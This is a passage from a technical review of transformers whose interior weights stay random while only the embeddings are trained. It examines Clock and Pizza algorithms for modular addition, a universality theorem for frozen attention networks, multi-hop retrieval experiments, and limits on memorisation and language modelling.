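$$s_g=\underset{a,b,c}{\text{mean}}\ \cos\angle\left(\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_a},\ \frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_b}\right)$$

The Pizza uses only the sum of the two vectors, so the two gradients are equal and $s_g=1$. In an ideal Clock, the gradients point at angles $w(c-b)$ and $w(c-a)$, so the cosine between them is $\cos w(a-b)$, which averages to 0 over all inputs.

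**Distance irrelevance** concerns the scores of correct answers, $L_{ab}=Q_{ab,a+b}$:

$$q=\frac{\text{mean}_d\ \text{std}\,(L_{ab}\ :\ a-b=d)}{\text{std}\,(L_{ab}\ :\ \text{all }a,b)}$$

In the Pizza, the correct score is proportional to $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$, so it is the same for all pairs with the same difference, and $q=0$. In an ideal Clock, all correct scores are equal, which leaves $q$ undefined. In real networks the scores vary somewhat, and if this variation is unrelated to the difference between the inputs, $q$ is close to 1.

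| Model | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ideal Pizza | 1 | 0 |
| Zhong and colleagues' trained Pizza | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Ideal Clock | 0 | undefined, near 1 with noise |
| Zhong and colleagues' trained Clock | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Random transformer | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Only the distance irrelevance supports the Clock label. At 0.88, it is almost the same as the trained Clock's 0.85 and well outside the range of 0 to 0.4 that Zhong and colleagues give as typical for a Pizza. The gradient symmetricity, also 0.88, is much closer to the Pizza's than to the Clock's. It falls short of 0.98, the cut-off that Zhong and colleagues used to sort their models, so the network isn't a clean Pizza either. But they also write that symmetric gradients can rule out a Clock, since multiplying the inputs makes the gradients asymmetric, so by their reasoning the gradient symmetricity counts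 against the label.

The comparison is also loose. The two reference models had one layer, a width of 128, a modulus of 59 and no layer normalisation, while the random transformer had two layers, a width of 1,024, a modulus of 199 and normalisation throughout. Width matters because Zhong and colleagues found that wider models tend more towards the Pizza. At a width of 1,024, after several tries, they obtained a fully trained transformer with ordinary attention whose scores, 0.995 and 0.156, are typical of the Pizza.

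Two high values could also come from a third method, which suits frozen MLPs particularly well. In the random transformer, the number entering each hidden MLP unit has a typical size of 0.01 × 32 = 0.32. For inputs this small, GELU is almost a parabola:

$$\mathrm{GELU}(z)\approx\frac{z}{2}+0.4\,z^2$$

The frozen MLP therefore computes squares. If $(x,y)$ is the average of the two points on the circle, then

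$$x^2-y^2=\tfrac12\cos w(a+b)+\tfrac14\cos 2wa+\tfrac14\cos 2wb$$

The first term is exactly what the Clock computes. Each of the other two depends on only one number, so the embeddings can cancel them using a second circle with twice the step. The remaining score does not depend on $a-b$, which would make distance irrelevance high. Both numbers enter only through the sum of their vectors, which would also make gradient symmetricity high.

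Zhong and colleagues saw circles related in this way in their trained Pizza model, where the second circle compensated for pairs that were nearly opposite on the first. Nobody has looked for such circles in the random transformer, so this is only a possible explanation. A lot of unrelated variation in a Pizza model's scores would also raise distance irrelevance and lower gradient symmetricity, and could produce the same two numbers.

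The squaring method would also explain why it helps to use only a few directions. A quadratic function of $m$ variables has $m(m+1)/2$ coefficients, and each row of the unembedding has 1,024 adjustable entries. By this rough count, a row can represent any quadratic function of up to 44 directions. At a width of 16, the limit is five directions, enough for two circles, and the random transformer of that width failed at modular addition. This fits what Zhong and Andreas call subspace selection, in which the trained embeddings keep the activations in a few directions where the frozen network already computes the desired function.

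Later work casts doubt on the distinction between Clocks and Pizzas. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examined the published Clock and Pizza models and concluded that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained 703 networks of each of four kinds, including the two kinds of transformer said to learn Clocks and Pizzas. In both, the inputs to the first layer of MLP neurons were spread over a disc in nearly the same way, as in the Pizza. They conclude that the pure Clock does not occur naturally.

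They also found that neither measurement always tells the two architectures apart. Their statistics show that gradient symmetricity still separates the two groups strongly on average, but a single network's value isn't enough to determine which method that network uses. The only evidence for calling the random transformer "Clock-like" is a single pair of numbers.

Listing the frozen MLPs' outputs for all 39,601 possible inputs would be more informative and would take little compute. It would show whether the random layers double an angle, multiply coordinates or do something else. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues used this method to confirm the angle-doubling step in their trained models, but Zhong and Andreas do not report such a check for the frozen MLPs.

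### Circuits built by hand

There is even less evidence about how the models solve parenthesis balancing and decimal addition. Zhong and Andreas report how accurate the models are and how widely their activations spread, but they show no attention patterns or embedding plots. Instead, they give a hand-designed circuit for each task to show that a two-layer transformer can solve it with only a few dimensions per position.

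| Task | Seen in the random transformer | Hand-built circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | values attend to markers, the final marker to its value | induction heads, with a width of at most twice the vocabulary |
| Modular addition | a circle in the token vectors and the two measurements | three Pizzas, with a total width of 6 |
| Parenthesis balancing | no mechanism reported | a running average, then attention to its lowest point |
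| Decimal addition | no mechanism reported | sums weighted by powers of ten |

The circuit for modular addition uses Pizzas, but the same paper calls the trained solution Clock-like. The two can differ because the circuits only prove that a small solution exists and do not describe what training finds.

**Parenthesis balancing.** Let $d_i$ again be the nesting depth after $i$ symbols. A first-layer head with uniform attention computes the average $d_i/i$ at every position. In the second layer, the last position attends to the position with the lowest average, or to the latest such position if there is a tie. The string is balanced exactly when the last position attends to itself and its average is zero.

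For `()()` the averages are 1, 0, 1/3 and 0. The lowest value occurs at positions 2 and 4, and the tie goes to position 4, so the circuit accepts the string. For `())(` the averages are 1, 0, −1/3 and 0. The lowest is at position 3, so the circuit rejects the string, even though it has as many opening parentheses as closing ones.

A frozen head could not follow this recipe literally on long strings. To break ties, the circuit adds a small bonus $\varepsilon i$ to position $i$ and multiplies everything by a large factor $T$:

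$$\text{score}(i)=T\left(-\frac{d_i}{i}+\varepsilon i\right)$$

With 60 symbols, $\varepsilon$ must be below 1/900, or the bonus for later positions could outweigh a negative depth at position 30. For position 60 to score just 3 higher than position 58, $T$ must then exceed 1,350. Scores within a single string can therefore differ by more than a thousand, but no score in the illustrative head can exceed about 80, however well the embeddings fit. A random transformer that solves the task must be using a softer version or a different method, such as prefix sums.

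**Decimal addition.** Let $a_j$ and $b_j$ be the digits of the two numbers, lowest first, and $c_j$ those of the answer. To find digit $i$, the circuit computes

$$x_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_j10^{\,j-i},\qquad y_i=\sum_{j\le i}b_j10^{\,j-i},\qquad z_i=\sum_{j<i}c_j10^{\,j-i}$$

and outputs $c_i=(x_i+y_i-z_i)\bmod 10$. For 39 + 71, the second digit of the answer comes from 3.9 + 7.1 − 0 = 11, which gives 1. The third comes from 0.39 + 0.71 − 0.10 = 1. The circuit never works out a carry separately. The carry is what remains after subtracting the digits already written.

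Zhong and Andreas get the powers of ten by putting $10^i$ into the position vector for digit $i$, a construction they call crude. With ten digits, these entries reach ten billion, and in a model with layer normalisation they would shrink everything else in the vector to almost nothing.

There is a simpler rule that involves only neighbouring digits. A carry into digit $i$ occurs exactly when

$$a_{i-1}+b_{i-1}>c_{i-1}$$

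A column produces a carry exactly when the written digit is smaller than the sum of the two digits above it, because writing it dropped a ten. In 39 + 71, the first digits add up to 10 and the model wrote 0, so there is a carry. The model therefore needs only five digits for each step, always at the same distances from the position where it writes. This fits the success of MixiT's fixed attention patterns and the damage that random position vectors did to addition. But as with the parentheses, nobody has yet examined whether a random transformer works this way.

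## Why does a suitable embedding exist?

With the interior frozen, training can change only what enters the network and how its output is read. Liu and colleagues proved that this is enough for transformers made only of attention layers to match any given smaller transformer. If the random interior is wide enough, some embedding makes it compute exactly the same function as the smaller model. They call such a wide model a universal transformer, a name it shares with an unrelated recurrent architecture from 2019. The proof mostly counts linear equations, and the count also gives the required width, which grows exponentially with the number of layers.

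### Exact simulation

The transformers to be imitated, the targets, have $L$ layers, $H$ heads per layer, head size $d$ and input size $d_{\text{in}}$. They have no MLPs, residual connections, normalisation or biases. Let each row of $X$ represent a token as a vector with a single 1 in the place of its symbol. Then $d_{\text{in}}$ is the vocabulary size, and $XE$ looks up the embeddings. A wider interior $F$ with unembedding $U$ is universal for these targets if

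$$\text{for every target } T \text{ there is an } E \text{ such that}\quad F(XE)\,U=T(X)\quad\text{for every input } X$$

The same $F$ and $U$ work for every target. The embedding depends on the target but not on the input, and the outputs match the target's exactly at every sequence length.

Universal approximation is a different property. A universal approximation theorem shows that, for a given function and tolerance, some network approximates the function within that tolerance. The result in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* is of this kind, even though the weights are random, because the error only shrinks as the soft prompt gets longer. The approximation theorem for Frozen-QK is also of this kind. In *In-Context Algorithm Emulation in Fixed-Weight Transformers*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also control a frozen model through its prompt, to any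 desired precision, but they construct the weights for the purpose.

Universality also differs from Turing-completeness, which concerns computations of unlimited length, because a universal transformer runs through a fixed number of layers once. Liu and colleagues compare it to a universal Turing machine, with the embedding as the program, but a universal Turing machine can imitate machines far larger than itself. A universal transformer is more like the universal circuit that Leslie Valiant described in 1976, a fixed circuit that can imitate every circuit up to a given size.

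### One head, one layer

In the simplest case, the target and the wide random model compute

$$T(X)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(XW_Q(XW_K)^\top\big)\,XW_VW_O$$
$$F(XE)\,U=\mathrm{softmax}\big(XER_Q(XER_K)^\top\big)\,XER_VU$$

Tokens are rows here, so the matrices multiply from the right. The matrices $R_Q$, $R_K$, $R_V$ and $U$ are random and fixed. The two lines agree for every input if

$$E\,\big[\,R_Q\;\;R_K\;\;R_VU\,\big]=\big[\,W_Q\;\;W_K\;\;W_VW_O\,\big]$$

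If the queries and keys match, the attention patterns match too, so softmax can be ignored and the remaining problem is linear in $E$. The bracketed matrix on the left, $R$, has $m$ rows, where $m$ is the width of the random model, and $2d+d_{\text{in}}$ columns. Each token's embedding therefore has $m$ adjustable entries and must satisfy $2d+d_{\text{in}}$ equations.

Take $d=d_{\text{in}}=1$ and a width of 3, and suppose the three columns of $R$ are (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0). For a target with the weights 3, 1 and 2, the embedding $(e_1,e_2,e_3)$ has to satisfy

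$$e_1+e_3=3,\qquad e_2+e_3=1,\qquad e_1+e_2=2$$

and the solution is (2, 0, 1). Other target weights only change the right-hand sides. The method fails if the columns depend on each other. If the third were (1, 1, 2), the sum of the first two, the third result would always be the sum of the other two, and no embedding could produce 3, 1 and 2.

A random draw almost never has this defect. The columns are dependent only if a certain determinant is zero, and the determinant is a polynomial in the random entries. Unless a polynomial is zero everywhere, its zeros have no volume, so a draw from a Gaussian or uniform distribution avoids them with probability 1. The condition doesn't involve the target, so one draw serves all targets. The embedding is then

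$$E=W\,(R^\top R)^{-1}R^\top$$

where $W$ is the right-hand bracket of the matching condition. Anyone who has the target's weights can calculate this embedding directly, without gradient descent.

### Why the width grows like $H^L$

With several layers and heads, information can take different routes through the network. In a model with two layers of two heads, it can pass through either head in the first layer and either head in the second, so the output is a sum of four terms. In general,

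$$X^{L}=\sum_{h_1,\dots,h_L}A^{L,h_L}\cdots A^{1,h_1}\;X\;M^{1,h_1}\cdots M^{L,h_L}$$

where $A^{l,h}$ is the attention pattern of head $h$ in layer $l$ and $M^{l,h}$ is the product of its value and output matrices. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, had already used this expansion to study how attention layers make tokens alike. The wide random model has the same expansion with its own matrices, and Liu and colleagues match the two path by path. Once the first layer's queries and keys agree, so do its attention patterns. That makes it possible to match the second layer's queries and keys, and so on up the network.

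A query in the third layer of a two-headed model reads a vector that has arrived by four different routes, and the embedding has to produce the right result for each. For three layers, head size 28 and a vocabulary of 30, the count is as follows:

| What has to match | Routes so far | Columns per route | Columns |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Queries and keys, layer 1 | 1 | 112 | 112 |
| Queries and keys, layer 2 | 2 | 112 | 224 |
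| Queries and keys, layer 3 | 4 | 112 | 448 |
| Output | 8 | 30 | 240 |
| **Total** | | | **1,024** |

The 112 comes from two heads, each with 28 columns for queries and 28 for keys. In general the number of columns is

$$N=2Hd\,\big(1+H+\dots+H^{L-1}\big)+H^L d_{\text{in}}$$

The theorem states that the random transformer is universal with probability 1 if $m\ge N$ and the entries of all the fixed matrices, including the unembedding, come from distributions with a density. This remains true even if all layers share the same random weights.

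The proof for deep models needs an extra step, because many columns now contain the same random matrices as factors and are no longer independent draws. Finding one interior whose columns are linearly independent is enough, since it shows that the determinant is not identically zero. Liu and colleagues construct such interiors from zeros and very few ones. In the single-head version, the embedding has one block for each layer's queries and keys and one for the output. Each layer reads the first block, and its value matrix then moves all the blocks forward by one place. With several heads, the blocks form a tree, and each head's value matrix keeps the blocks for routes through that head and deletes the rest.

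In the example, the embedding has 30 × 1,024 = 30,720 entries, while the target has 20,160 weights. The embedding has room for the whole target, so the algorithm may never have been in the random weights.

The equations also cover targets as wide as the random model. They contain the target's matrices only in products with one row per input symbol, so the number of equations doesn't depend on the target's width. At least in exact arithmetic, an attention-only model of width $N$ with a frozen random interior can therefore compute everything that a fully trained model with the same width, heads, layers and head size can.

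This does not apply directly to Zhong and Andreas's models, even leaving aside their MLPs and normalisation. Liu and colleagues give every head a full $m\times m$ value matrix, whereas in GPT-2 the product of a head's value and output matrices has rank at most the head size. In the example, 456 of the 1,024 columns have to pass through each first-layer head, and a matrix of rank 28 cannot keep them apart.

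### How much of the cost is unavoidable?

For an attention-only target with the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2 (12 layers of 12 heads, head size 64 and input size 768), the formula gives a width of about 8 × 10¹⁵. Liu and colleagues show that part of this growth is unavoidable for any simulation that reproduces the target's attention patterns. They prove that such a simulation needs

$$m\ge H^{L/2}$$

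which is still about 3 million for the same target.

The proof favors the wide model by giving it the target's attention patterns and letting both $E$ and $U$ depend on the target. With an input size of one, each path through the target multiplies the input by a number. There are $H^L$ of these numbers, and for some attention patterns no path can offset an error on another, so the wide model must match every number. Its numbers depend linearly on the product $UE$, which has $m^2$ entries. If $m^2$ is smaller than $H^L$, there are more equations than unknowns, and the wide model cannot reproduce some target. With a fixed unembedding, as in the universality theorem, only the $m$ entries of $E$ are free, and the same argument gives $m\ge H^L$, so the formula's growth with depth is the best possible for this method.

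Liu and colleagues leave open the possibility that a wide model could still produce the right outputs through different attention patterns. Solving a single task also requires much less than imitating every target, so the bound does not imply that a deep random transformer needs millions of dimensions to balance parentheses.

The exponential growth comes from putting all the instructions into the input. *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers* (2023) proves a comparable theorem for random networks without attention, in which only the normalisation parameters are trainable. Such a network can reproduce any network smaller by a factor of roughly the square root of the width. It has trainable parameters in every layer, whereas an embedding has to carry the last layer's instructions through all the earlier layers.

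### Residual connections, MLPs and normalisation

Residual connections fit into the proof easily. They let a path skip a layer, so each layer offers $H+1$ routes instead of $H$.

MLPs are harder because of their nonlinearity. Liu and colleagues cover the gated kind, which many recent language models use:

$$\big[\sigma(SW_g)\odot(SW_u)\big]W_d$$

Here $S$ is the output of the attention layer and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. The embedding has to match the argument of $\sigma$ exactly, but it can rescale the other factor, $SW_u$, freely to control how much each frozen hidden unit contributes. GPT-2's MLPs have no such linear factor, so the proof does not apply to them. The proof can also require a very large width. If the target in the example had MLPs with 120 hidden units, the required width would rise from 1,024 to about 3.3 billion, or 11 billion with residual connections.

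The argument fails with layer normalisation, because the standard deviation it divides by depends on all $m$ coordinates, while the equations control only certain linear combinations of them. For example, if a head averages two token vectors of length one, the result has length 0.71 when they are perpendicular and zero when they are opposite. The angles between embeddings in the wide model generally differ from those in the target, so normalisation would rescale the same mixture by different amounts in the two models. The mismatch varies with the input, and no fixed embedding can correct for it in general.

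The theorem also assumes exact real numbers. On a computer, it matters how close the columns of $R$ are to being dependent, as measured by the smallest singular value of $R$. If this value is tiny, the solution for $E$ contains huge entries that nearly cancel, and small rounding errors in them lead to large errors in the result. A square Gaussian matrix with 1,024 rows typically magnifies relative errors by a factor of several thousand, and bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, already has rounding errors of up to 0.4%. A model of exactly the minimum width could therefore be useless in practice, even if it is universal in exact arithmetic. With four times as many rows as columns, the factor for a Gaussian matrix drops to about 3. In deep models the errors compound, because $R$ contains products of several random matrices. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random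 Transformers* also bounds the length of the prompt vectors by a quantity inversely proportional to a smallest singular value.

### Retrieval in several hops

To find out whether gradient descent can find such embeddings, Liu and colleagues used parenthesis balancing and a harder form of retrieval. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, had introduced this task, called $k$-hop induction heads. The model has to repeat an induction head's lookup $k$ times, each time starting from the place where the previous hop ended:

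$$p_0=n,\qquad p_{j+1}=1+\max\{s<p_j:\ x_s=x_{p_j}\},\qquad \text{answer}=x_{p_k}$$

In the string baebcabebdea, the last token is an a. The previous a is at position 6, and a b follows it, so the 1-hop answer is b. The last b before that one is at position 4, and a c follows it, so the 2-hop answer is c. There is no earlier c, so the 3-hop answer is a special "does not exist" symbol.

Sanford and colleagues proved that $\lfloor\log_2 k\rfloor+2$ layers are enough for $k$ hops, although the task seems to need one layer per hop. Once every position holds the result of two hops, one more lookup gives the result of four. Their fully trained models followed this pattern, with four layers handling up to 4 hops, five up to 8, and six up to 16. An embedding can't make up for missing layers and heads, however wide the model is. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*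 (2026) proves that one attention-only layer with $k$ heads cannot solve the task with $k+1$ hops.

Liu and colleagues used strings over four letters and set the width of each model by their formula. For 1 to 4 hops the models had two, three, four and four layers and widths of 456, 1,024, 2,280 and 2,280. They compared their constructed sparse interior, a random interior (averaged over five seeds) and full training:

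| Task | Sparse, attention only | Random, attention only | Fully trained, attention only | Sparse, with residuals and normalisation | Random, with residuals and normalisation | Fully trained, with residuals and normalisation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Parentheses | 100% | 94.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93.0% |
| 1 hop | 30.2% | 29.4% | 8.4% | 100% | 96.1% | 100% |
| 2 hops | 33.2% | 30.5% | 51.8% | 100% | 85.7% | 100% |
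| 3 hops | 39.2% | 32.6% | 99.5% | 100% | 92.6% | 100% |
| 4 hops | 39.4% | 35.2% | 95.6% | 100% | 89.2% | 100% |

Their 20% baseline for random guessing is too low, which makes the attention-only scores look like partial success. Neighbouring letters in their strings always differ, so some answers are much more likely than others. With one hop, the answer is never the current letter, so guessing among the other three is right about a third of the time. With two hops, the answer is the current letter about half the time. In a string such as bab…a, the first hop leads to the second b and the next one back to an a. Similarly, a model that looks only at the current letter can score about 29% with three hops and 34% with four.

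The attention-only random models barely exceeded these figures at best, and with two hops they fell well short. Residual connections alone raised the 2-hop score from 30.5% to 54.3%, but a model could score roughly that by repeating the current letter, which a residual connection carries straight to the output. Clear evidence of retrieval on this task appeared only when normalisation was added, which raised the score to 85.7%.

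### An embedding that exists and one that training finds

Liu and colleagues interpret the low attention-only scores as a failure of optimisation. The theorem guarantees that these models have the capacity, but gradient descent does not find the right embedding. The rise from 30.5% to 85.7% on the 2-hop task is consistent with this interpretation but is imperfect evidence for it. The fully trained attention-only model reached only 51.8% on that task, so the experiment does not show that a network of this shape can solve it. Residual connections and normalisation also change what a network can compute, not only how easily it learns.

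The 3-hop result is much stronger evidence. Full training of an attention-only network reached 99.5%. The random interior had exactly the width that the theorem requires, so the linear equations have a solution that reproduces the trained network, including its errors. Embedding-only training scored 32.6%, even though Liu and colleagues also trained the unembedding, which the theorem keeps at its random values. The gap is nearly as large for the 4-hop models, 95.6% against 35.2%. Rounding errors might spoil the calculated embedding in practice. Solving the equations for the trained 3-hop network and running the result would show whether they do.

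Normalisation, the component that breaks the proof, made the biggest difference to training. It raised the accuracy of random models that already had residual connections from 5.5% to 96.1% with one hop, from 43.9% to 92.6% with three and from 41.6% to 89.2% with four. The initial scale of the embeddings probably explains this. Their entries start with a standard deviation of 0.02, so at width 1,024 a token vector has length 0.64. Normalisation stretches it to 32, 50 times as long. Attention scores multiply two such vectors, so the differences between scores become 2,500 times as large. Without normalisation, the first layer's scores initially differ by less than a thousandth, and small changes to an embedding have almost no effect on where a head attends.

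In later layers, the token vectors become alike. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas proved that in attention-only networks with sufficiently small weights, the differences between tokens shrink doubly exponentially with depth. When all tokens look the same, the output doesn't depend on which of them a head selects, so the loss provides little signal for changing the attention scores. Full training can escape this problem by enlarging the query and key matrices, which are frozen in embedding-only training.

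Residual connections help by carrying each token's own vector forward through the network. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections* (2025) proves that they speed up gradient descent even in a single-layer transformer, by making the problem better conditioned. Deep transformers can be trained without them, but the methods described in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) depend on careful control of how signals propagate, which default random weights do not provide.

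Frozen MLPs had no consistent effect. In random models with normalisation, adding them lowered the 2-hop score from 85.7% to 66.2% and the 4-hop score from 89.2% to 70.9%, but raised the 3-hop score from 92.6% to 98.7%.

The sparse interior scored 100% on all four retrieval tasks once it had residual connections and normalisation, while the random one never did. In their attention-only form, the two have the same capacity, so the difference is probably in how easy they are to train. In the sparse interior, each entry of the embedding serves one purpose, such as a query in a particular layer. In the random interior, every entry affects all the queries, keys and outputs, so an update that improves one disturbs the others.

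Fully trained transformers can also fail to learn what they can represent. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies a related task that alternates $k$ lookups given in the input with $k$ fixed ones that the model has to learn from the training data. A transformer with about $\log k$ layers can represent this task. But the paper proves that if the training data include only the full task, learners that rely on averages over the data, a standard model of gradient descent, need a number of examples or steps that grows exponentially with $k$. If the data also include shorter chains, gradient descent on a suitable transformer needs only polynomially many examples.

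## What can embedding-only training not do?

Random transformers do badly when they have to store many unrelated facts, model ordinary language or reproduce the behaviour of a network with a wide interior. Zhong and Andreas attribute these failures to the small number of directions in which a frozen interior can compute anything useful. Dong and colleagues attribute them to depth, because tokens become harder to tell apart after more random layers. Some of the evidence also fits the simpler explanation that the default random weights may be the wrong size for the network's width.

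### Memorising random associations

The memorisation task has no rule to discover. Zhong and Andreas assigned a random answer from 0 to 511 to every pair of numbers, where each number has 512 possible values, and trained two models, each with two layers and width 128, to recall all 262,144 answers. Each answer takes $\log_2 512 = 9$ bits, so the whole list contains about 2.36 million bits. Training ran for 21,000 passes through the list, and by the end neither model was still improving.

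| | Fully trained | Random transformer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answers recalled | 80.5% | 4.5% |
| Bits recalled | 1,900,177 | 106,876 |
| Trained parameters | 659,584 | 262,784 |
| Bits per trained parameter | 2.88 | 0.41 |

The random transformer has fewer trained parameters, but this explains only part of the gap. If it had stored 2.88 bits in each trained parameter, it would have recalled 32% of the answers, seven times as many as it did.

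The bit counts are rough because a correct answer counts as nine bits and a wrong one as zero, even if the model had partly narrowed it down. A model that had narrowed every answer to 22 equally likely candidates would also score 4.5%, but it would have stored about 4.5 bits for every pair. The loss on the list would have measured stored information better.

Full training adds 396,800 interior parameters and 1.79 million recalled bits, or 4.5 bits per added parameter. That is well above the average of 2.88, which suggests that a trained interior adds storage and probably also makes the embeddings more useful as storage.

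Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, show how that can work. They study models that memorise several facts about each subject, such as a person's birthplace, occupation and language. In their construction, a person's vector is the sum of codes for all of these facts, and the MLP picks out the code that the question asks for. For $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, they prove that an embedding dimension of

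$$d = 6R\log N + 1$$

is enough. Their trained models worked in a similar way. When the researchers froze the MLP and gave the subjects suitable new embeddings for an entirely new set of facts, the model answered correctly without further training. The MLP had learned to select, and the facts were in the embeddings.

Zhong and Andreas's task is a hard case for this scheme. If the first number is the subject and the second is the relation, there are 512 relations, and the formula gives a dimension in the tens of thousands, while the models had only 128. Each subject's vector would have to hold 512 × 9 = 4,608 bits in 128 entries, or 36 bits per entry, which is more than a 32-bit number can hold. The vectors for the second number and the unembedding can store some of this information, so the calculation doesn't prove the task is impossible, but even the fully trained model did not reach 100%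 accuracy.

The random transformer's selector must also come from the frozen layers, and at this width they barely provide one. Inputs to the hidden MLP units have a typical size of only 0.01 × √128, or 0.11. GELU is almost linear for inputs this small, with a quadratic term about a tenth as large as the linear one. A linear layer can only add a contribution from the first number to a contribution from the second, so it can't produce the pair-specific output that a random list requires. Training can strengthen the quadratic term through better directions, but it starts from a weak signal.

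### Writing simple stories

Zhong and Andreas trained models with two and four layers on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They trained for five epochs with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. The fully trained models reached a loss of 1.35, while a random transformer of width 512 reached 2.64. The fully trained models therefore gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 26%, compared with about 7% for the random transformer.

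A fully trained model of width 32, with about 0.7 million parameters, did about as well as the random transformer of width 512, with about 10 million trained parameters. With two layers, the narrow model had only about 25,000 parameters in its interior. Training these helped about as much as making the embedding tables 16 times wider. Adding layers did not help the random transformers, which did better with two layers than with four.

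The generated text shows how well a model with a loss of 2.64 writes. In the prompt, a boy named Max has built a very tall tower. One continuation begins sensibly, with the tower falling and Max hurting his knee, but a few sentences later it reads "Max are very bad and Max." Zhong and Andreas call the text largely grammatical and count the repeated references to Max as long-distance dependencies. But the prompt contains the name five times, so a head that only averages over the context would pick it up.

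It is also unclear how much the random layers contribute. Residual connections carry each token's vector straight to the output, so the trained tables can learn which words tend to follow which without the random layers. Zhong and Andreas do not report the loss of a model with those layers removed. Without that measurement, the result shows that a model can learn some language despite having random layers, but not that the layers contribute much.

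### Imitating another random transformer

To vary the difficulty more systematically, Zhong and Andreas generated small random transformers and trained others to imitate them. The targets had three layers, two heads, a vocabulary of 512 tokens and widths from 4 to 128. The inputs were random sequences of 40 tokens. Embedding-only training minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target's predictions $\tilde p$ and the imitator's predictions $p$:

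$$\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,p)=\sum_v \tilde p(v\mid x)\,\log\frac{\tilde p(v\mid x)}{p(v\mid x)}$$

The error is zero when the two distributions agree. The random transformers closely matched only targets much narrower or shallower than themselves. Their error rose sharply as the target widened from 12 to 16 and then to 32 dimensions, and fully trained transformers imitated the targets much better. Zhong and Andreas conclude that random transformers may be able to learn only computations that fit into a low-dimensional subspace.

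Width changes more than the number of dimensions, however. With weights of standard deviation $\sigma$ and width $m$, the attention scores of a random head have a standard deviation of about

$$(\sigma\sqrt m)^2=\sigma^2 m$$

because normalised vectors have length $\sqrt m$. Zhong and Andreas made the targets' query and key weights ten times larger than usual, so $\sigma = 0.2$. (Their appendix also gives 0.4, which would make the scores four times as large.) At width 12, the scores then have a standard deviation of about 0.5, and the target attends fairly evenly to all tokens. At width 32 the figure is 1.3, and at width 128 it is 5.1, which is enough for a few tokens to receive nearly all the attention. A wide target is therefore harder to imitate for two reasons: it uses more dimensions, and its attention is more selective.

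The researchers checked that the targets had similar output entropy at every width, but this does not control for how selective their attention is. Reducing the weights as the width grows would separate the effect of width from the effect of attention selectivity.

The same problem affects the random transformers of width 16 that failed on the algorithmic tasks. With the default $\sigma = 0.02$, their attention scores have a standard deviation of 0.006. No embeddings can raise a score above about 0.16, so no token can receive more than about 1.4 times as much attention as another. Such a model cannot retrieve one item from a long list, even if the task needs very few dimensions. Testing narrow random transformers with larger frozen weights would show how much of the effect of width is due to the scale of the weights.

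### Measuring subspace selection

Zhong and Andreas tested their explanation by measuring how widely the activations spread. They ran trained models on randomly chosen inputs, collected the vectors after the embedding and after each layer, and calculated how much of the variance lies in the ten most important directions. If $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ are the eigenvalues of the vectors' covariance matrix $C$, this share is

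$$\frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_{10}}{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_m}$$

They then did the same for the ten individual coordinates with the highest variance, using the ten largest diagonal entries of $C$ in the numerator instead. They call these coordinates neurons.

The comparison distinguishes a subspace from a sparse sub-network. If all activations vary along the single direction (1, 1, …, 1), one principal component explains all the variance, but every neuron carries an equal share of it. In a sparse sub-network, a few neurons would carry most of the variance.

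The percentages below are for the ten principal components. The models have a width of 1,024, except for memorisation (128) and language modelling (512).

| Task | Model | Embedding | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Modular addition | fully trained | 42.0% | 21.5% | 13.8% |
| | random | 72.9% | 63.6% | 44.7% |
| Decimal addition | fully trained | 45.3% | 87.0% | 87.3% |
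| | random | 55.1% | 72.7% | 63.5% |
| Retrieval | fully trained | 35.5% | 83.5% | 47.7% |
| | random | 31.3% | 30.0% | 21.5% |
| Parenthesis balancing | fully trained | 72.0% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| | random | 74.9% | 85.8% | 80.9% |
| Memorisation | fully trained | 15.0% | 25.3% | 23.4% |
| | random | 27.5% | 27.5% | 24.7% |
| Language modelling | fully trained | 29.5% | 27.3% | 24.3% |
| | random | 43.0% | 30.2% | 31.8% |

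If the variance were spread evenly, ten directions would explain about 1% of it at width 1,024, 2% at width 512 and 8% at width 128. In all the models, the variance is more concentrated than that. The top ten neurons explain only 1.6 to 4.9% of it in the random transformers of width 1,024, so it is not concentrated in individual neurons. This is expected, because Gaussian weights have the same distribution for every coordinate of the vector.

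The comparison between random and fully trained models is less clear. Modular addition fits the idea that random transformers rely on fewer directions. On decimal addition and parentheses, the random models start out more concentrated, but the fully trained ones are more concentrated after the first layer. In retrieval, the random transformer is less concentrated at every stage, with 21.5% after the second layer compared with 47.7% for the fully trained model. At width 512, the random transformer's embeddings are more concentrated (51.3% against 31.4%), but after two layers the fully trained model is more concentrated.

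Retrieval probably spreads over many dimensions because it has 127 possible answers. If the vectors for those answers were equally long and equally far apart, they would fill 126 dimensions, and ten directions would explain only about 8% of the variance. A model of width 1,024 can easily fit 126 dimensions. The retrieval result is therefore compatible with a modest version of subspace selection, in which the task must need few dimensions relative to the model's width, but it contradicts a stronger version, in which a random transformer works in a smaller subspace than a fully trained one.

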